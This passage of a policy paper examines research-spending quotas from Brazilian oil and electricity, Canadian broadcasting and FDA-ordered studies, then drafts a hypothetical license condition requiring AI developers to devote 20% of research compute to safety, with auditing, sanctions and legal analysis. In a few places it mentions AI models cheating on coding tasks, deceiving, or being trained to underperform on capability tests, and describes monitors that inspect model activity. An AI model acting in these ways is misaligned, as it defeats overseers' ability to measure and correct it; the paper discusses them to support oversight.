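| 2024 | 4.2 |

The total for the ten years is about R$24 billion. The annual amount doubled between 2020 and 2021 because it depends on oil output, oil prices and the exchange rate, which have little to do with how much useful research needs funding. Universities can't double their staff in a year. In the early years of the clause, they put much of their share into new laboratories, where money can be spent faster than on research projects. AI developers' revenue has also grown quickly, so a quota based on revenue could likewise grow faster than the supply of safety researchers.

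Companies submitted 758 projects in 2024, by Moura's count, including 421 in applied research, 37 in basic research and 16 in environmental research. The environmental projects, about 2% of the total, were the only ones whose main category was harm to people outside the industry, though some of the applied projects may also reduce pollution or accidents. This suggests that a general research quota would do little for AI safety unless it specified the subject.

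No published evaluation appears to compare the companies' research with what they would have done without the clause. Petrobras, which has owed most of the money, opened its own research center in the 1960s, so some of the in-house share probably paid for work it already intended to do. Relabeling existing work is harder for the half spent outside the company, because a university has to receive the money and a regulator can check that it did, though that check does not show whether the research was worth doing.

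### Brazil's electricity companies

Brazil's electricity companies had similar clauses in their individual contracts until Congress put the requirement into a general law. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (2000) requires electricity distributors to spend at least 0.5% of net operating revenue on research each year. The minimum is 1% for transmission companies and most generators. Companies that generate only from wind, sun, biomass or small dams are exempt.

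A generator with net revenue of R$1 billion owes R$10 million. It spends R$4 million on its own projects, supervised by the electricity regulator, ANEEL. The other R$6 million leaves the company, with R$4 million going to a national science fund and R$2 million to the Ministry of Mines and Energy for planning studies. Customers ultimately pay the full R$10 million through the electricity tariff.

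Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), examined the program in 2021 and found problems at almost every step. According to its published summary, the research money due for 2011 to 2019 came to R$14.6 billion.

The worst problem was with the government's share. TCU calculated in its full report that less than 3% of what the ministry and the science fund collected over those nine years went to electricity research. The rest paid for other science programs or stayed in the Treasury as a surplus, which the government can use to pay interest and reduce its debt. The auditors thought this turned a research charge into something close to a tax. But in earlier rulings, the court had treated such transfers as within the government's discretion, even though they weakened the policies the money was meant for. Brazil had done the same with a telecommunications technology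 fund, where about half of the money used had gone to other purposes.

Collection was also weak. From 2016 to 2019, companies told ANEEL that they owed the ministry R$1,225 million, but the Treasury recorded only R$969 million. Nobody had noticed the R$256 million gap, because the ministry relied on what companies declared and ANEEL did not regard collection as its job. No agency checked the declarations against the legal formula.

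Companies also underspent on their own projects, and by the end of 2019 they had built up R$3.1 billion in unspent obligations. Most of the arrears arose before 2012 and then grew with interest at Brazil's benchmark rate. Charging interest removes the gain from delay, but a company that fails to find good projects one year then has to find even more of them the next. In 2020 the government gave up on part of the research and used unspent money to lower electricity bills during the pandemic.

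After each project ends, the company submits a final report and a financial audit, and ANEEL judges the project's merit and costs before deciding how much of the spending to recognize. A company could therefore learn years later that ANEEL will not recognize its spending on a risky project, which gives it a reason to choose safer ones. In 2021 ANEEL had 12 people for this work, and they also ran an energy efficiency program.

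According to the regulator, 12 years of projects produced about 4,900 papers, 1,637 postgraduate degrees and 345 applications for patents and other intellectual property. These figures show that real research took place, but not how much of it was useful or would have happened without the requirement. TCU found that the public could not get the projects' results, so other companies and researchers could not easily build on them. It praised ANEEL's strategic calls, in which the regulator names a problem important to the whole sector and companies propose projects on it.

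The longest evaluation, by GESEL (2022), a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, covers projects from 2008 to 2015. It was itself a project under the program, supported by five electricity groups subject to the duty, so it is not an independent test of whether the quota works. TCU considered the evaluation a good use of the money because it led to useful suggestions.

### Canadian television spending

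The largest quota applies to television. Under a 2010 policy, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, required the big English-language television groups to spend at least 30% of the previous year's gross revenue on Canadian programs. The CRTC wrote the percentage into their licenses. Because the quota is based on the previous year's revenue, a company knows its obligation before the year starts.

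Broadcasters would have made a good deal of Canadian news and sport anyway, because both attract viewers. The CRTC therefore set a second minimum, within the 30%, for "programs of national interest", mainly drama and documentaries. These cost more to make than news and sport, and a Canadian station can usually buy an American drama for much less than the cost of making its own. At least three quarters of the second minimum had to go to independent producers. A group with revenue of C$1 billion and a 5% rate for programs of national interest had to spend at least C$300 million on Canadian programs, including C$50 million on programs of national interest, of which at least C$37.5 million had to go to independent producers.

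The drama requirement is closer to a safety research share than the mobile or oil rules are. AI developers already do a great deal of research, and the proposals for a floor would reserve part of it for the kind least profitable to them. But drama is easier to recognize than safety research, and anyone can judge a finished program when it airs.

The rules also limited how much spending a group could postpone. It could fall up to 5% short in one year if it made up the difference in the next, and it had to clear any shortfall by the end of the license term. A group required to spend C$300 million in a year could postpone up to C$15 million. The Canadian mobile condition had no such yearly limit.

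In 1999 the CRTC stopped requiring conventional stations to spend a set amount and relied on a minimum number of hours for drama and similar programs, much as the FCC's children's guideline does. Stations can meet an hours requirement with cheaper programs. In the following years, private English-language stations spent less on Canadian drama and more on foreign programs. This is only a rough test of the spending rule, because audiences and advertising were also shifting, but concern about the balance of spending was one reason the CRTC returned to a percentage requirement in 2010.

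At the next renewal, in 2017, the CRTC gave all the large English-language groups the same 5% minimum for programs of national interest. Producers objected that some groups had been spending more than that, and the federal cabinet sent the decisions back. In 2018 the CRTC raised the minimum to 7.5% for Bell and 8.5% for Corus, largely based on past spending, and left Rogers at 5%. Setting minimums this way protects existing production, but a company that spends more in one term can receive a higher minimum in the next. If an AI agency did the same with Larkfield's safety spending, the company would have a reason to keep that spending low before the agency first measured it.

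Since 2023 the CRTC has been able to impose such duties through orders as well as licenses, including on streaming services. The system may change considerably. Mondaq's *Canadian Broadcasting Regulation in 2025 and Implications for the Year Ahead* expected a 2026 decision to inform new obligations that could vary with a company's size, market power or business model.

### Studies that the FDA orders

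US drug law instead requires particular studies, whatever they cost. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried to use a regulation to make companies test drugs in children, but a federal court struck it down in 2002 because Congress had not given the agency that power. Congress granted the power the next year in the Pediatric Research Equity Act. A company that wants approval for a new active ingredient, or for a new use or form of an existing one, must study it in children unless the FDA waives or postpones the requirement. The FDA often postpones it because the adult trials finish first and the agency does not want to delay the drug's approval.

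Many of the postponed studies are very late. In a 2018 *JAMA Pediatrics* paper, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 222 pediatric studies that the FDA had required for drugs and new uses approved from 2007 to 2014. Companies had completed 75 (34%), although the typical drug had been approved almost seven years earlier. The requirement did produce information, and the share of these drugs and uses with pediatric information on the label rose from 16% at approval to 41%.

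Under a 2007 law, the FDA can also require safety studies after approval to assess a known serious risk, follow up signs of one, or look for one that the data suggest might exist. In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies and had not begun 20%. Some delays are not the company's fault, such as those caused by a shortage of patients willing to join a trial of a drug they can already buy.

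Weak penalties are probably another cause. The FDA can fine a company for missing a safety study, but the maximum in a single proceeding is $10 million, which is little for the maker of a successful drug. If a pediatric study is late, the agency publishes a letter saying so, but the law does not let it withdraw the drug's approval for that reason alone. A separate law gives a company six more months without generic competition if it completes pediatric studies that the FDA has requested. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, that protects up to $500 million of sales.

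Congress addressed part of the problem in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a trial to confirm a drug's benefit be under way before the agency approves the drug early on incomplete evidence. An AI agency could likewise require a safety study to start before it grants a license. It would have far more influence over Larkfield then than after customers have come to depend on the model, so the study would be more likely to happen.

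### How companies respond to a quota

| Duty | Minimum | Base | Who does the research or work | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian spectrum licenses, 1983–2026 | 2% | adjusted revenue from the license, averaged over its term | company's choice | yearly report; audits only on request by 2014 | companies regularly exceeded it |
| Brazilian oil contracts, from 1998 | usually 1% | gross revenue of the most productive fields | at least half outside the company in older concessions | ANP reviews spending | R$24 billion due in 2015–2024 |
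| Brazilian electricity companies, from 2000 | 0.5% or 1% | net operating revenue | 40% company projects, 60% paid to government | ANEEL reviews finished projects | R$3.1 billion unspent by companies; under 3% of government's share used as intended |
| Canadian television groups, from 2010 | 30%, including 5–8.5% for programs of national interest | previous year's gross revenue | three quarters of the smaller minimum by independents | yearly reports to the CRTC | no controlled evaluation |
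| FDA-required studies | named studies | none | company's choice | deadlines and published status | 34% of pediatric and 54% of post-approval studies completed |

The research percentages required in Canada and Brazil are small compared with those in the AI proposals, even when converted to the same base. Suppose Larkfield has revenue of $2 billion and a research budget of $1 billion, and spends 9% of that budget, or $90 million, on safety. It would already exceed a quota of 2% of revenue, which is $40 million. A floor of one third of the research budget would require $333 million, or nearly 17% of revenue. We can learn little from a quota that companies already meet about how they would respond to one that forced them to more than triple their spending.

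A Chinese tax rule provides better evidence on a demanding threshold. Companies can pay a much lower corporate tax rate if their research spending exceeds a set share of sales, which has ranged from 3% to 6% depending on the company's size. The economist Zhao Chen and colleagues found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that many companies reported spending just above the threshold. They estimated that about 24% of reported research spending was other expenses relabeled as research, but also that real research increased and made companies more productive.

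If Larkfield relabeled the same proportion of its $333 million, about $250 million of real safety research would remain, almost three times what it spent before. That supports a floor, but relabeling may be more common in AI than the Chinese figure suggests. An accountant can often tell office costs from research, but even specialists disagree about whether some projects are safety or capability work. The Chinese companies also gained a tax cut by complying, while Larkfield would gain only permission to continue.

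Relabeling is easier to detect than poor research. The Canadian mobile condition specified what kind of work counted, but not how good it had to be. ANEEL judges the merit of finished projects, but this is hard to do fairly because good research often fails. ANEEL's strategic calls and the FDA's orders reduce the problem by specifying the research question in advance. But officials have to know which question matters, and the FDA can draw on decades of experience with drug trials, while an AI agency would have no comparable experience.

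Sending the money outside the company makes relabeling harder and can spread the results. In Brazil, the choice of recipient mattered a great deal. Oil companies pay accredited universities directly, and the universities can start work as soon as the money arrives. The electricity companies' payments to the ministry and the science fund went into the federal budget, where they competed with every other use of public money, and almost none of the money was spent on electricity research.

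## How a safety research condition would be written, measured and enforced

The closest a leading AI developer has come to accepting a research quota was in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI. It set up a Superalignment team, then disbanded it less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said its compute never came close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets quarterly and researchers could ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

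OpenAI had not defined what it was promising. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips when it made the pledge, the team might have expected to have 20,000 of them throughout the four years, or only 5,000. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said the pledge had covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept that version of the pledge only if they knew how much compute every team used for safety.

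### A model condition

A license condition would have to specify what the percentage is a share of, what period it covers, whose work counts, who checks compliance and what happens after a shortfall. None of the US bills contains such a condition, so the example below is hypothetical. An accelerator is a specialized chip, such as the H100, that trains or runs AI models.

1. In each license year, the holder must devote at least 20% of its research compute to safety research.
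2. Research compute is all the accelerator time that the holder and its affiliates use or pay for, except time that serves outside customers, screens their requests for misuse, or stands idle. The holder must convert it to H100-equivalent hours at ratios that the agency publishes.
3. Safety research is work whose main purpose is to discover, measure or reduce the risk that AI models cause serious harm, and whose results the holder publishes within six months. The agency may approve exceptions for results that would be dangerous to publish.
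4. Routine product testing, the monitoring of models in use and the training of models for release do not count as safety research.
5. The holder must log every computing job. An auditor assigned by the agency must check the log and report within 90 days of the end of the year.
6. A holder that falls short by up to two percentage points must make up the missing hours the next year. A holder that falls further short must pay one and a half times the market price of the missing hours into a fund for outside safety research.

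The floor is a simple formula:

safety research share = safety research compute ÷ all research compute

The license holder complies if the result is at least 0.20. Converting to H100-equivalents stops a developer from meeting this threshold by giving its safety teams the oldest chips. Nvidia's older A100 performs a little under a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so 60,000 A100s would count as about 19,000 H100-equivalents.

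The condition covers the whole company because compute moves easily between projects. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, its reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If a condition applied to only one model's training, a developer could likewise move its capability research to other models.

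### Compute, money or staff

The safety share could be measured in people or money instead of compute. Headcount is the easiest to understand, but it is becoming a poor measure because AI agents now do much of the research. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time, for every workday of human labor. Suppose Larkfield employs 1,000 researchers and 200 of them, or 20%, work on safety. If it also runs 3,100 agents, all on capability research, safety gets 200 of 4,100 workdays, or less than 5%. An agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's, but headcount would leave out the agents' work entirely.

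AI agents can do safety research too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project from April 2026 in which nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the task's performance gap in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The task had a numerical score, which many safety questions lack, so the comparison probably overstates the agents' ability to do safety research.

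The project also shows a weakness in counting compute. At $2 an hour, $18,000 rents one accelerator for about a year, so renting 60,000 accelerators for a year would cost as much as roughly 58,000 such projects. Larkfield would run out of people to choose the questions and check the answers long before it ran out of chips. But some safety research needs a lot of compute, and one of Kahn's sources said a lack of it held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas.

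Spending covers chips, salaries and data in a single figure. The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives has a definition of spending that could serve as the base, but it does not separate out safety research. Putting a price on a company's use of its own models is harder. The heaviest tenth of agent users in OpenAI's research organization each use more than $7,000 of tokens a day at customer prices, or more than $1.75 million over 250 working days, but OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. If customer prices were twice the cost, Larkfield could make a true safety share of 10% appear as 18% by valuing its safety teams' usage at customer prices and everyone else's at cost.

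Compute has no such pricing problem. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. As agents take over more of the work, compute will supply research labor as well as run experiments. An agency could set the minimum in compute and also require the company to report staff and money, so that a safety department with many chips and hardly any people would stand out.

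### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield has grown to 500,000 accelerators, all equivalent to H100s. That is less than a third of OpenAI's computing capacity, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Larkfield uses 300,000 accelerators for research and 200,000 to serve customers. A floor of 20% of research compute would require it to use 60,000 for safety research. It uses 5%, or 15,000, so it is 45,000 short.

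Larkfield can close much of that gap by relabeling other work. Suppose 12,000 accelerators already test products before release, and 18,000 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the license defines safety research loosely enough, Larkfield can count all 30,000 and move only 15,000 from capability research. It then reports 60,000 and complies, but only 30,000 accelerators do safety research, a true share of 10%. Half of the reported total is relabeled work, about twice the proportion Chen and colleagues estimated for Chinese companies seeking a research tax cut.

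The result is different if the floor is 20% of all compute, including the accelerators that serve customers.

| | 20% of research compute | 20% of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Required for safety research | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Already doing safety research | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Relabeled | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Actually added | 15,000 | 55,000 |
| Safety research afterward | 30,000 | 70,000 |
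| True share of research compute | 10% | 23% |

To require the same 60,000 accelerators, a floor on all compute would have to be 12%.

Using all compute as the base removes one way to cheat. If the floor applied only to research compute, Larkfield could claim that 50,000 accelerators running its own coding agents were developing customer products. That would shrink the research base to 250,000 accelerators and the requirement to 50,000. With all compute as the base, relabeling those accelerators would not change the requirement.

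But that base also penalizes a company for gaining customers. If Larkfield bought another 200,000 accelerators to serve them, its safety requirement would rise from 100,000 to 140,000 accelerators, nearly half of its research compute, although its research had not changed. The floor is meant to change the balance between safety and capability research, so research compute is the better base. To prevent companies from labeling research accelerators as customer service, the agency could accept that label only where billing records or usage logs show outside customers.

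### Deciding what counts as safety research

Monitoring is a large and ambiguous category. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to produce their outputs, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If 100,000 of Larkfield's research accelerators ran monitored agents and reinforcement learning, another 20,000 would do the monitoring. Counting those 20,000 along with the 30,000 relabeled accelerators would bring Larkfield's total to 65,000, so it would comply without adding any safety research.

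The model condition excludes monitoring because it applies existing methods to protect the company's own systems. Developing a better monitor would count. The exclusion might lead a company to spend too little on monitoring so that it can fund research that counts. A license could prevent this by including a separate duty to monitor.

Training is harder to divide between safety and capability work. OpenAI says it is improving its reward models, which score a model's behavior during reinforcement learning, to better detect unsafe behavior. A reward model that catches an AI cheating on a coding task makes the AI safer, but probably also better at coding. A floor could follow Westover and Sheffield in counting doubtful work as capability work and treating activities that use little compute as negligible. But a company would then get no credit for some valuable research because it also improved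 the product.

Even work that clearly qualified would give a developer some of that benefit. In modeling their own proposal, Lifland and colleagues assume that devoting 25% of compute to safety research advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capability research. If the same ratio held for Larkfield, 60,000 accelerators doing safety research would advance its capabilities as much as 12,000 doing capability research. The ratio is an assumption, not a measurement, but if it holds, a floor would slow capability progress less than the number of accelerators it moved would suggest.

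Requiring companies to publish their safety research can partly replace a precise definition of it, because publication removes most of the reason to use safety compute for secret capability work. Companies could withhold code that would reveal a model's design. Lifland and colleagues would start with a low minimum for safety compute, such as 5%, which would do little harm even if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules were producing safety progress.

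A company that has to publish its safety experiments may keep its best models and methods out of them, which would make the research less informative about the models that matter most. Lifland and colleagues also consider letting safety research stay internal, with auditors checking its purpose and estimating how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its own models. That would keep the research relevant, but it would require the judgments that publication was meant to avoid. As a compromise, the model condition requires companies to publish results but not code. A company could meet this requirement with a vague paper, so an agency would probably have to set a minimum standard, such as enough detail for another developer to repeat the experiment.

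### What an auditor could check

Larsen and Dean wrote the most detailed audit design so far, for a cap on capability research. Each company would keep a database of all its computing jobs. For a research job, the entry would show the owner, the type of chip, the time window, the accelerator-hours, and the code and data, as well as which agent started the job and which further jobs and agents it started. The company would add up the hours, classify the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgment, and estimate how much capacity was idle. It might publish the result every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it.

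Lifland argues that nearly any restriction on research inputs needs such an audit, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored compute. A floor is slightly less vulnerable to this evasion, since the company has to show where its safety compute is. But hiding capability research would still reduce the compute total used to calculate the floor. If Larkfield concealed 50,000 accelerators, it would have to devote 60,000 to safety research instead of 70,000.

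An auditor can check the total number of accelerators against purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity meters. If each H100 used 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 500,000 of them would draw about 700 megawatts. A reading of 850 megawatts would suggest that more than 100,000 accelerators were missing from the records, or that the company had misreported which chips it used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, a public database, estimates the compute available to some of the largest developers, which gives an agency a rough outside check.

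The auditor can then compare the job logs with the hours available. Larkfield's 300,000 research accelerators provide about 2.63 billion hours a year. If the logs accounted for 2.5 billion, the auditor would ask about the other 130 million, some of which would be downtime and spare capacity. A useful rule would count any hours the company could not explain as capability research, which would give it a reason to keep complete logs.

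To test whether work is labeled correctly, Larsen and Dean suggest that a company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Suppose Larkfield said it used 60,000 accelerators for safety research, but half of them were really used for other work that had been relabeled. If an auditor drew 30 projects this way and could recognize relabeling, the chance of finding no relabeled projects would be about one in a billion. But the sample would give only a rough estimate of the amount, typically between 19,000 and 41,000 relabeled accelerators. With 300 projects, the range would narrow to about 27,000 to 33,000. If only 5% of the work were relabeled, a sample of 30 would miss it entirely about one time in five.

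Auditors can't determine a project's main purpose from logs. Suppose Larkfield trains a model to report its own mistakes honestly. One auditor might call that research on deception, and another might call it product training. Auditors also can't easily tell whether a project is good, or whether the company would have done it without the floor. Larsen and Dean worry most about capability work being misclassified as safety research and about capability research on other companies' compute, and warn that both can happen without anyone lying. For example, managers who know the company is short of safety hours will tend to describe borderline projects as safety research.

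They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade it. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be 30,000 of Larkfield's accelerators, half of what the floor requires. An audit with that margin could tell a company at 20% from one at 5%, but not from one at 15%. A floor on safety research is harder to audit precisely than a cap on capability research, because safety research is a much smaller part of the total.

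### What developers have disclosed

Larkfield's starting share of 5% is close to Anthropic's estimate of about 6% for one week in July 2026, the only recent figure from a leading developer. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the same week. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor metrics such as these, which would make Anthropic's next disclosure more useful than its first.

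OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about how much of its compute goes to safety. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research and moving safety workloads first to its new secure environments, but it did not say what fraction of its compute this work used. Its 20% figure for monitoring is a fraction of the compute being monitored, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%.

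Financial figures from 2025 show how much developers spent on research more clearly than what the research was for. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimated Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but could not separate out staff costs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI used those documents to compare that spending with the cost of their final training runs. So developers can already produce a figure for research compute that is good enough for investors, but dividing it between safety and capability research would be new.

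Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates each company's share of safety research by using a language model to classify the titles of its research outputs. The author cautions that the results are not fully comparable, because Google DeepMind's come from an index of papers and the other companies' from posts on their websites. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that used 10,000 accelerators. It would be a poor basis for a required minimum, since a company could raise its share by splitting one safety paper into three.

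### When the condition would apply

An agency has the most influence before it grants the first license, because the company can't operate without one. But a new applicant may have little research to measure, and a company that knows when it will be measured can prepare. If the agency looked only at the week before the application, Larkfield could move 45,000 accelerators to safety research for that week at a cost of about $15 million, then move them back. Keeping them there for a year would cost about $790 million. For the first license, requiring a research plan, a working log and a named auditor makes more sense than requiring a particular share of compute for safety research.

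A test at renewal uses the full record, but it comes late. If Larkfield had a five-year license and needed to average 20%, it would need to do 300,000 accelerator-years of safety research. If it stayed at 15,000 accelerators for four years, it would have done only 60,000 and would need to put 80% of its research compute into safety in the fifth. It would more likely ask the agency to waive the shortfall, and the agency would have to agree or refuse to renew the license of a company with millions of customers. By then, Larkfield would also have replaced its models several times.

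A yearly condition would average out the effect of a large training run, which might take up most of the research accelerators for three months, and still let the agency find a shortfall before it becomes unmanageable. At renewal, the agency could address repeated breaches and reconsider the required percentage, using several years of evidence about what companies had discovered with the compute.

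The agency must also decide whether 20% is a hard floor or a processing guideline. Under a hard floor, a company at 19.9% would break the law, although no audit could reliably distinguish it from a compliant company at 20.1%. Under a guideline, the commissioners would review the 19.9% company's case and could consider the quality of its research and the auditor's margin of error.

An agency could set two numbers for the share of resources a company devotes to safety research, such as a hard floor of 10% and a guideline of 20%. A company at 5% would be in breach, one at 14% would face a review, and one at 20% would be approved by staff. The gap between the numbers should be at least as wide as the audit's margin of error, so that the agency never penalizes a company whose true share may meet the guideline. The main danger is that companies would treat 10% as the real requirement, so reviews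 would have to be thorough enough to give companies a reason to reach 20%.

### Sanctions

The penalty has to cost more than compliance. Giving safety research another 45,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each would cost about $790 million a year (45,000 × 8,760 hours × $2). A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in the U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, comes to $365 million a year, so Larkfield would save more than $420 million a year by ignoring the floor and paying the fine. The fine would have to be about $2.2 million a day to match the cost of compliance, and more if Larkfield expected its capability research to earn more than the rent on the chips.

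If Larkfield can relabel 30,000 accelerators, it has to move only 15,000, at a cost of about $263 million. That is less than the fine, so it would comply on paper. If the agency then tightened its definition to rule out the relabeling, full compliance would again cost more than the fine, and Larkfield would rather pay the fine. An agency that makes its audits stricter therefore has to raise its penalties too, or companies may stop trying to comply.

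A fixed fine also deters companies less as they grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, a fine of $365 million a year would be less than 1% of the company's compute and infrastructure spending. If 60% of such a company's spending went to research, as in Larkfield's case, raising safety's share of research from 6% to 20% would cost about $3.4 billion a year, or nine times the fine.

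The model condition therefore sets the payment at one and a half times the market price of the missing accelerator-hours. Larkfield would owe about $1.18 billion for a shortfall of 45,000 accelerators, so doing the research would be cheaper. The payment would grow with the company, and the money would still fund safety research.

The payment might not deter relabeling, because the agency will not always catch it. Relabeling 30,000 accelerators saves Larkfield about $526 million, and the payment for those hours would be about $788 million. If that were the only penalty, relabeling would be profitable unless the chance of getting caught was above two thirds. Tripling the price for misreported hours would lower that to one third. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures where false statements carry legal liability, eventually in their financial disclosures. They expect a chief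 executive and board who might be liable to check the numbers much more carefully.

A full ladder might look like this.

| Step | When it applies | Effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Make up the hours | up to 2 points short | up to 6,000 more accelerators for safety research the next year |
| Payment at 1.5 times the market price | more than 2 points short | about $1.18 billion if it stays at 5% |
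| Payment at 3 times the market price | misreported hours | about $1.58 billion for 30,000 relabeled accelerators |
| No new training runs above the compute threshold | two years of serious shortfall | next model delayed; customers keep existing ones |
| Shorter renewal | repeated breaches | another review within, say, a year |
| Revocation | deliberate fraud or refusal to allow audits | loss of the whole business |

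Stopping new training runs may be the most useful of the severe penalties. It would delay what the company wants most, but a hospital or bank that relied on Larkfield's current model would not lose access to it. The chips would probably not stand idle. When OpenAI researchers could no longer spend compute on Astra in August, they quickly found other uses for it. The agency would have to make sure that the company did not use the freed chips for capability runs below the threshold.

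A threat to revoke a license over a research shortfall is hard to believe, especially if no official thinks the company's current models are dangerous. Larkfield's managers would expect the agency to back down, much as broadcasters could expect the FCC to renew their licenses. The threat is more credible for fraud, because an agency can't supervise a company whose records it can't trust.

### Alternatives to a floor

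A license could require results instead of spending. Before training a larger model, for example, Larkfield might have to show that it could detect deception by its current model in 95% of test cases. It could then use the cheapest method that worked, and it would gain nothing by relabeling other work as safety research. But the agency would need a test that predicted behavior outside the laboratory, and developers would have a reason to design methods that did well only on that test. Some problems may also remain unsolved by the deadline. The agency would then have to block the larger model or lower the standard, whereas a company can always comply with a spending floor.

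Lifland and colleagues think a broader version would be ideal if a government could carry it out well. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work creates, and the law would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That compounds to about 11% a year, and they acknowledge that this is an enormous risk compared with what aviation regulators allow. A company could meet the limit through better security, safer designs or slower development. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press assessors for low ones, and officials could use them against a company they disliked. They also warn that a limit on near-term risk might not give companies enough reason to do long-term safety research. A floor on safety research is meant to fill that gap.

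A levy would have companies pay others to do the research. At $2 an hour, Larkfield's research compute costs about $5.3 billion a year, so a 20% levy would raise about $1.05 billion. The agency would not have to judge which of Larkfield's own projects were safety research. Outside researchers could also study problems that would embarrass the company.

Finding enough people to spend the money well would be difficult. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI said this helped make the fund one of the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research. The levy on Larkfield alone would be 140 times as large as that grant. OpenAI also argues that some alignment research depends on access to frontier models and large amounts of compute, which independent researchers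 often lack. The point is reasonable, though OpenAI has an interest in keeping such work in-house. A levy could address this by taking part of the payment as time on the company's own accelerators, with access to its models. Lifland and colleagues would let companies meet part or all of their safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

The floor could also rise with risk. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer exceeded one, policy would encourage it to shift resources toward spreading the benefits of AI or making further automation safer. A developer could choose the first option by serving more customers, so IFP's plan would not guarantee any additional safety research. A license could remove that choice and set the floor at, for example, 5% at first, 20% once a model could do most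 of a researcher's work, and 33% once it could do nearly all of it.

This would avoid imposing a heavy duty before anyone knew it was necessary. But it would make the requirement depend on capability tests, and a company near a threshold would gain from a low score. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect a model trained to underperform, for instance by training it further on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumped. Timing is a separate problem. If Larkfield crossed the 20% threshold in March, it would immediately have to devote 45,000 more accelerators to safety research, with no projects ready for them. A year to phase in the increase would give it time to hire and plan, but in that year its agents might advance capabilities a long way. A license could reduce the delay by requiring Larkfield to have a plan for the next level before it reached the threshold.

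## What US law would allow

A developer that had to move 45,000 accelerators to safety research, at a cost of about $790 million a year, would have good reason to sue. No US license carries such a condition yet, so judges would have to reason from cases about natural gas, tariffs, telephone service, building permits and raisins. They would normally decide first whether Congress had given the agency the power it claimed, and turn to the Constitution only if it had.

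### Adding a floor under a general mandate

Suppose Congress told a new AI agency to grant licenses in the "public interest" and didn't mention research, and the agency then required every developer to devote 20% of its research compute to safety. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. FPC* (1976). The NAACP and other groups had asked the Federal Power Commission to stop electricity and gas companies from discriminating in employment. They argued that ending discrimination was in the public interest, a phrase in both of the Commission's main statutes.

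None of the eight justices who took part thought the Commission had that power. The majority wrote that the phrase "is not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and takes its meaning from each statute's purposes, which here were to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices. Congress could have told the Commission to fight discrimination as well, but it had not.

The Supreme Court left the Commission the narrower power to stop a company from charging customers for back pay it owed to a victim of discrimination. The company would be paying twice for the same work, and the second payment was a measurable cost directly relevant to the Commission's job of setting fair rates.

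An AI agency with a mandate to prevent serious harm would have a better argument than the Commission had, because safety research is much more closely tied to preventing harm than fair hiring is to low gas prices. A targeted condition, such as requiring research on a weakness that tests found in Larkfield's current model, would be the easiest to defend. A 20% floor for every developer would be harder to justify this way, because it would require companies to research problems the agency had not found in their models.

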